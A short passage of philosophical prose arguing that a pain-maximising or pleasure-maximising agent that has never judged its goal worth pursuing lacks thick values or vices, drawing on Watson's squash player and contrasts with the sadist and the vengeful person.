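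This distinction matters for how we should treat an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent values anything. A full vice seems to involve an attitude towards what one wants. Watson's squash player, who longs for a moment to smash his opponent in the face with a racquet, isn't cruel if he sees nothing good in doing so. A sadist sees something good in it, perhaps his own enjoyment, and a vengeful person thinks the victim deserves to suffer. A pain maximiser could give neither reason, because it may enjoy nothing and it counts everyone's suffering alike. It would therefore lack the sadist's vice, even though it would do more harm than any sadist.

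Approval can mislead us in the same way. Many people would readily say that a pleasure maximiser values happiness, although it differs from the pain maximiser only in what it maximises. If the pain maximiser has no thick values because it has never judged its goal worth pursuing, the pleasure maximiser has none either.
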